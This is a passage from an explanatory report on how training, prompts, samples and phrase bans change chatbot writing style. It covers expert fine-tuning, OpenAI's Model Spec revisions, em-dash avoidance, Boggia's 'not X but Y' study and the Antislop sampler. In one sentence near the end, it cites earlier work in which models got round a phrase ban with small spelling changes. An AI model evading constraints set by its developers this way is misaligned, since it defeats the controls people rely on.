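Descriptive sentences are also limited to 25 words, and writers have to break up long noun phrases such as "forward turbine overheat thermocouple terminal tags".

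Nieminen fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct on example answers written by technical writers at the Swedish aerospace company Saab, along with engineers' source documents paired with finished manuals. Technical writers, including some who had not helped make the data, preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 68% of the time. The evaluation covered accuracy, helpfulness, format and Simplified Technical English separately. In their comments, the writers said the fine-tuned model followed the standard better and invented less.

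This is fairly direct evidence that a small set of expert data can improve both style and content. But the comparison model was small and already old, so the preference for the expert-trained model's text doesn't show that it was as good as a technical writer's.

### Are narrow forms easier to learn?

The studies so far use such different tests that they can't show whether a model learns a form with strict rules more easily than open prose, though it seems natural that it would.

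| Document | Trained on professionals' text? | Who judged | Was style judged separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes (Burn and colleagues) | Yes | 13 physicians | Partly |
| Hospital summaries (Jeong and colleagues) | Yes, with simulated edits | Automatic measures, nurse practitioners | No |
| X-ray reports (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Automatic measures only | Only as overlap in wording |
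| News stories (BBC) | On BBC material, details unpublished | Journalists, before publication | No published result |
| Legal judgments (Polish exam) | Not tested | Examiners | Yes |
| Aircraft manuals (Nieminen) | Yes | Technical writers | Yes |

Some results fit the idea. Of the three kinds of Swiss discharge notes, those for planned chemotherapy improved most with fine-tuning, although they had the fewest training examples. These admissions are probably more routine than the other two kinds, so their notes may be more alike. Notes on simple cases also scored about three points higher than notes on complex ones, but that could be because simple cases have fewer facts to get wrong, not because of style.

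Other results don't fit the idea that models do better with more structured text. At Irvine, clinicians deleted 59% of the lay terms in the physical exam section, which is more structured, and 44% of those in the patient's history. They deleted fewer terms per section from the physical exam, about 3 compared with 19, but that section is shorter. And in the literary experiments, fine-tuning worked well on open prose.

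Strict rules clearly make writing easier to check. A program can count the words in a sentence or look up each verb in an approved list, and a developer can use the result as a reward in training, as happened with explicit constraints in Olmo 3's training. In *Editorial Alignment* (2026), a group of encyclopedia editors agreed on a written standard for AI text that includes following the existing rules on abbreviations and avoiding figurative language. A program could check abbreviations quite reliably, but identifying figurative language takes some judgement.

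Persuasion is even harder to put into a rule. A brief has a fixed form, but a lawyer still has to work out which argument will persuade the court. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark based on briefs to the US Supreme Court, lists weak persuasive phrasing and poor logical links to the surrounding headings among models' common faults.

### Is professional style the right target?

One objection is that professionals disagree about good style. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) points out that radiologists describe the same findings in very different ways. A subspecialist at Irvine complained that the drafts sounded like an internal medicine doctor's. Cho's team found that 28 of 207 clinicians there changed the drafts heavily and 4 changed nothing. Jeong's team asked three nurse practitioners whether each of 25 edits was a general improvement or a personal preference, and all three agreed on only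 16.

A model trained on many clinicians' notes may therefore learn an average that suits none of them exactly. Removing personal preferences from the training data only partly solves this, because some edits that look personal are probably useful. In Jeong's experiment, two of the three models improved less at matching clinicians' summaries when the researchers removed such edits. An organisation can instead choose a standard, as the aerospace industry did, or adapt the model to each writer. Clinicians who disagree over bullet points may still agree on larger matters, such as keeping a note from reading like a transcript.

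The other, more serious objection is that much professional prose is poor, and much of the rest is unsuitable for anyone outside the profession. Burn's team reports that junior staff write most discharge notes and that the notes vary in quality, yet such notes were both the training data and the standard for the automatic scores. A model that imitates them perfectly will also copy their omissions.

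American patients can now read many of their clinicians' notes online, but they may not understand abbreviations that save a colleague time. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* tested GPT-4o on rewriting 20 cardiology summaries in plainer language. The new versions scored as more readable on all three readability formulas. For the summaries rewritten as a whole, medical experts agreed in 88% of ratings that patients would understand them, but in only 85% that they were correct, which is worrying. Because the raters were experts, the study can't show how well patients would understand the text.

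Professional style therefore suits a document for a known professional reader, but it is a poor default for an assistant that talks to everyone. In the invented example, the clinician's note is better for the doctor who sees the patient next, while the chatbot's paragraph would be better for the patient, provided it described carpal tunnel syndrome as only the likely diagnosis. Professional style doesn't have to mean jargon, since Simplified Technical English is plainer than most chatbot prose.

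## How far can the style be changed without expert data?

Expert data are expensive. In the literary experiment, one passage by a trained writer cost $75. Developers and users have cheaper methods, some of which can almost eliminate a particular phrase or construction. A few sample texts can also bring a model's prose closer to a given writer's. But these methods mostly change wording, while a professional also decides what to include, in what order and for which reader.

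### What developers write down

A developer can describe the style it wants in a public document, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version included two sections on style. "Be approachable" made a warm, empathetic and helpful manner the default, and "Use appropriate style" covered formatting, such as when to use bullet points. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI dropped most of the Spec's detailed style guidance.

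OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Model Spec was revised because, as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. For style, this means adapting to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). However, the model shouldn't adopt an opinion because it guesses that users would like to hear it, although they can ask it to argue for a particular view.

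In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI classified too many things as style. The old Spec had sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz thinks these deserved more weight, not less.

Deleting a rule from the Spec doesn't by itself change a model's prose. A written rule affects a model only if the developer trains the model on it or includes it in the model's instructions, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A model can also keep habits it copied from its training examples after the rule is deleted. Under the new aim, prose should become more varied if the model adapts to each user, but users may get the same long answers and tidy lists as before if it adapts to what raters prefer on average. OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods and will share the results later.

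A system prompt, the set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, is quicker to change than a model's training and easier to undo. Milička and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5 the instructions that ChatGPT used had a clear effect on its style. Selectable personalities also work through instructions, but OpenAI had rewarded the "Nerdy" personality during training as well, and its references to goblins spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen it.

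Developers can also change a chatbot's default style through an update. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026 to sound more natural and use fewer long bulleted lists. This is OpenAI's own description of the change, not a measurement of it.

### Asking for no em dashes

On 14 November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if a user asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all of that user's conversations. Altman called this a small win in the post, which Digital Trends quotes. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT had previously ignored this instruction. The announcement did not cover ChatGPT's default style.

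It may seem odd that a model that could write working code couldn't leave out a punctuation mark. But an instruction usually only makes a dash less likely, and the model faces the same choice many times in one answer. Suppose an answer has 100 places where a dash would fit, and at each one the model avoids it 99% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance of an answer with no dashes is:

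0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Almost two in three answers would still contain a dash. For 95% of answers to have none, the model would have to avoid the dash about 99.95% of the time at each place where it could use one.

Altman's post gave no figures. In the closest independent test, Freeburg found that GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes despite an explicit ban, but that model predates the announcement. Freeburg and Druck both found that later OpenAI models use few em dashes even without being told to avoid them, so the instruction probably matters less now.

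### Showing the model a sample

Most people would struggle to describe their own style, but they can easily paste in something they have written. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested whether models can imitate a person's style from such samples, using the writing of 400 people: journalists, employees of the energy company Enron, bloggers and Reddit users. Six models each turned a summary of one of the person's texts into a new text, with five other samples of that person's writing to work from. Four of the models also did this without the samples.

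The researchers trained classifiers to recognise each person's writing. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, the table shows the percentage of texts for which a classifier's five best guesses included the right person.

| Kind of text | Person's own texts | Model, no samples | Model, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94.9 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Emails | 79.8 | 28.9 | 59.6 |
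| Blogs | 95.5 | 19.6 | 44.3 |
| Reddit posts | 89.7 | 19.1 | 35.6 |

The samples closed about 60% of the gap between the model and the person in news and emails, but only a third in blogs and less than a quarter on Reddit. The news result is weaker evidence that the model copied style, because a classifier can often recognise journalists by the topics they cover, and the summary already gave the model the topic.

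Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly improved the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse, and in emails it lowered the average score of three models from 69% to 36%. The researchers suggest that samples on one topic show less of a person's range, so a few varied samples may be better than many similar ones.

Some of the house style clearly remained. Even when GPT-4o was given the samples, the detector GPTZero classed fewer than 1% of the model's news articles, blogs and Reddit posts as human. However, no human readers judged the imitations, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Results for newer models are mixed. In the 2026 study of imitated reviews, each model's imitations still resembled one another, but the clinicians in Zhao's study liked Gemini 2.5 Pro's imitations at least as much as their own summaries.

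Samples seem to work best for documents with a fixed form. In the Swiss study of discharge notes, putting four example notes in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 1,000 or more. Doctors wrote those four notes, so this method does use expert data, but very little.

### Turning down "not X but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares several remedies for one habit, the rhetorical figure epanorthosis. In chatbot prose it often takes the "not X but Y" form, as in "This isn't a kitchen. It's where memories are made."

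Boggia first measured how often models use the figure. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote short English texts in several genres, from prompts that didn't mention the figure. A program counted three forms: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y." Boggia then divided the models' rate by the human rate for the same genre to get an index, where 1 means models use the figure as often as people do.

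| Genre | Human texts, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Promotional texts | – | 26.4 | – |

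The clearest differences are in speeches, where Claude used the figure more often than people did, and in informal answers, where it used it less often. The excess in speeches came from the larger models, Sonnet (a rate of 37) and Opus (46), while Haiku's rate of 15 was close to the human rate. The p-values were 0.03 for speeches and 0.05 for informal answers, and Boggia acknowledges that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once. The human speeches are also old, with Jefferson and Lincoln among the speakers.

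The counting program may distort both results. In a check of the Italian version, 82% of the cases it found in models' texts were genuine, but only 17% of those in human texts were, because people often use "not" and "but" for an ordinary contrast. If the English version made the same errors, Claude would have used the figure about 11 times as often as people in speeches, and about three-quarters as often in informal answers. The overuse would be much greater than in the table, and most of the underuse would disappear. This correction is only rough, because it ignores cases that the program missed, and because Boggia didn't check the English version separately.

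Boggia tested the remedies in Italian. The table shows how often the figure appeared per 10,000 words.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Having the model rewrite its draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
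| Preference learning (DPO) | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern brought Claude's average for speeches and essays close to the rates in Boggia's human texts, about 14 and 12. But that average combines Sonnet and Opus, which stopped using the pattern altogether, with Haiku, which only roughly halved its use and still overused it. The fall in promotional texts could be due to chance.

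For the two training methods, Boggia paired emphatic passages with plainer paraphrases. After DPO, the model ranked the training pairs correctly but used the figure slightly more often in new texts. One possible reason is that DPO rewards the model only for making the plain version more likely relative to the emphatic one. Suppose both versions start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the plain one to 0.5% and the emphatic one to 0.1%. The plain version is now five times as likely, which counts as success even though both have become rarer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may also contain the figure.

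Supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions worked far better, cutting the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because that run had 797 pairs instead of 570 and trained more parameters. Rates also varied a lot between runs even without a remedy, so the rise under DPO could be chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the drop under fine-tuning.

Removing the figure completely isn't the goal, since people use it too. Boggia's fine-tuning left the original model unchanged and stored what it had learned in a small add-on, called an adapter, whose strength can vary:

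weights in use = original weights + α × adapter

With α at 0 the adapter is off, and with α at 1 it works at full strength.

| α | Speeches | Promotional texts | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

With the adapter set to 0.75, the figure's rate in essays almost matched the human rate, but it had already disappeared from speeches at 0.5, so a single setting can't suit every genre. Each rate comes from only 12 texts, and the human rate for essays comes from one eighteenth-century author, Cesare Beccaria, so the match may be partly luck. Boggia also didn't measure whether the adapter changed the content of the texts.

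### Banning phrases

Other methods suppress thousands of phrases at once. For *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had models write 2,000 stories each and looked for words and phrases far more common than in human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Such ratios depend partly on which human text the stories are compared with. The human rates for single words came from a general frequency list, and a word like "stammered", which appeared at 2,043 times the listed rate, would be less unusual in human fiction.

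The simplest ban sets the probability of a phrase's first token to almost zero, but this also blocks other words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", the ban removes every word whose first token is "cat". The researchers' program, the Antislop Sampler, instead waits until the model has written the whole phrase. It then goes back to the first token, makes that token less likely and lets the model choose again:

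p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban. An s of 0.2 cuts a banned word's probability to a hundredth of what it was. Suppose that "tapestry" has a probability of 0.3 in a story and another word has 0.2. The ban reduces "tapestry" to 0.003, so the other word becomes much more likely. If the user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" may start at 0.99 and the next most likely word at 0.0005. After the ban, "tapestry" is still the most likely word, at 0.0099, so the model can use it where it belongs.

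The sampler can remove every listed phrase, and in the researchers' test it slightly improved the quality score. It can also catch sentence patterns such as "not X but Y", which it eliminated from a small Qwen model's output. But the constant backtracking reduced writing speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with a list of 8,000, though few users would need lists that long.

Paech and colleagues therefore also trained models to avoid the phrases, using a method they call final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the scores of the preferred tokens until they lead the rejected one by a set margin, then stops, and a penalty discourages changes to all other tokens. The table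 compares FTPO with other methods on Gemma 3 12B, using a list of 8,000 phrases.

| Method | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality (out of 100) | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO on the same examples | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |
| Simple ban on first tokens | – | 28 | – | – |

FTPO removed most of the phrases with almost no loss of quality, while DPO seriously damaged quality. DPO keeps pushing the preferred and rejected tokens apart even after the model favours the preferred one, and it doesn't stop the probabilities of other tokens from shifting. FTPO removed only 66% of the phrases from Llama 3.3 70B, because the researchers had to limit the training to avoid repetitive text.

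Language models gave all the quality scores. GPT-5 judged writing quality with a rubric focused on formatting problems, coherence and repetition, so the scores mainly show whether a method damaged the text. The researchers recommend repeating the test with human readers.

### What remains when the phrases are gone

If stock phrases were the main fault in chatbot prose, removing 83% of them should have raised Gemma's quality score, but the score stayed the same. An automatic judge may simply not mind the phrases as much as people do. But there is also a good reason to expect little improvement, which the following invented example shows. A chatbot might begin a local news story like this:

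> Libraries are not just buildings, but the heart of a community. The decision to close Marsh Lane library underscores the delicate balance between financial sustainability and public services, leaving residents with a profound sense of loss.

Without the familiar phrases, it might read:

> Residents are sad about the decision to close Marsh Lane library. It shows how hard it is to balance budgets and public services.

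A reporter might write:

> Marsh Lane library will close on 31 March after councillors voted 7–5 to save £140,000 a year. The nearest branch is four miles away, and the last bus back leaves at 4.10pm.

The second version is plainer than the first but has the same structure. It still opens with a general remark and tells readers how residents feel. The reporter opens with the news and mentions the bus, from which readers can work out who will lose most. A list of banned phrases could not have turned the second version into the third, because the date, the vote and the bus timetable weren't in the draft.

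The cleaned-up version also differs in register from a news report, which gives facts and leaves general reflections to the opinion pages. It still reads like the start of an essay. Telling the model to write as a reporter might correct this, but without the facts it would have to stay vague or make them up.

A phrase list could catch many of the clichés and some of the awkward wording that Chakrabarty's professional writers edited. But many of their edits corrected sentence structure or needless exposition, which have no fixed wording to search for. Paech and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models got around a ban by using small spelling changes or closely related forms of the forbidden words. Druck's figures for newer models suggest that new habits can also replace the old ones.

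A user can supply some of what is missing by telling the model the facts and who will read the text. In Chakrabarty's tests, more detailed prompts raised the models' scores, but writing students given the same details still scored higher.
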